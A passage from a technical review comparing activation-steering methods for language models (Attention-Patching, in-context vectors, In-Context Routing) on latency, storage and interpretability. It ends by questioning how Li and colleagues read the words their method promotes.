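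Attention-Patching is the largest of these interventions, but it adds almost no computation when answering a question, because the model multiplies by its output matrices anyway. Woo and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the first word of an answer took as long to appear with Attention-Patching as it did without demonstrations. In-context vectors took nearly one and a half times as long because of the extra adding and rescaling, and written demonstrations took 5 to 123 times as long, depending on their length. Keeping processed demonstrations in memory avoids most of that delay. Compared with this method, Attention-Patching made up for its calibration after about 25 questions with 8,000 tokens of demonstrations, and after about 9 with 16,000.

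Changing the weights requires a separate version of the output matrices for each task, about 8% of the model in this example. A fixed vector, by contrast, is easy to switch on for one user and off for another, or to add with a negative sign. The studies of these adaptive methods covered tasks with right answers and reference texts, so they provide no evidence on traits such as politeness or flattery, for which a negative sign is often useful.

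A fixed vector is also easier to inspect, since multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the words it promotes. The matrix in Attention-Patching acts like many steering vectors per layer, each with a strength that depends on the current token, so no single list of words describes its effect.

Li and colleagues interpret In-Context Routing by looking at the words it makes more probable across all twelve datasets. They highlight "capture", "connections" and "signs" as words related to reasoning. But these rank 46th, 29th and 32nd in their list, which begins with "dep", "court" and "forme" and also includes "acres", "pipe" and "bird". It is hard to see a connection with reasoning in these words without a similar list for random directions to compare them with.
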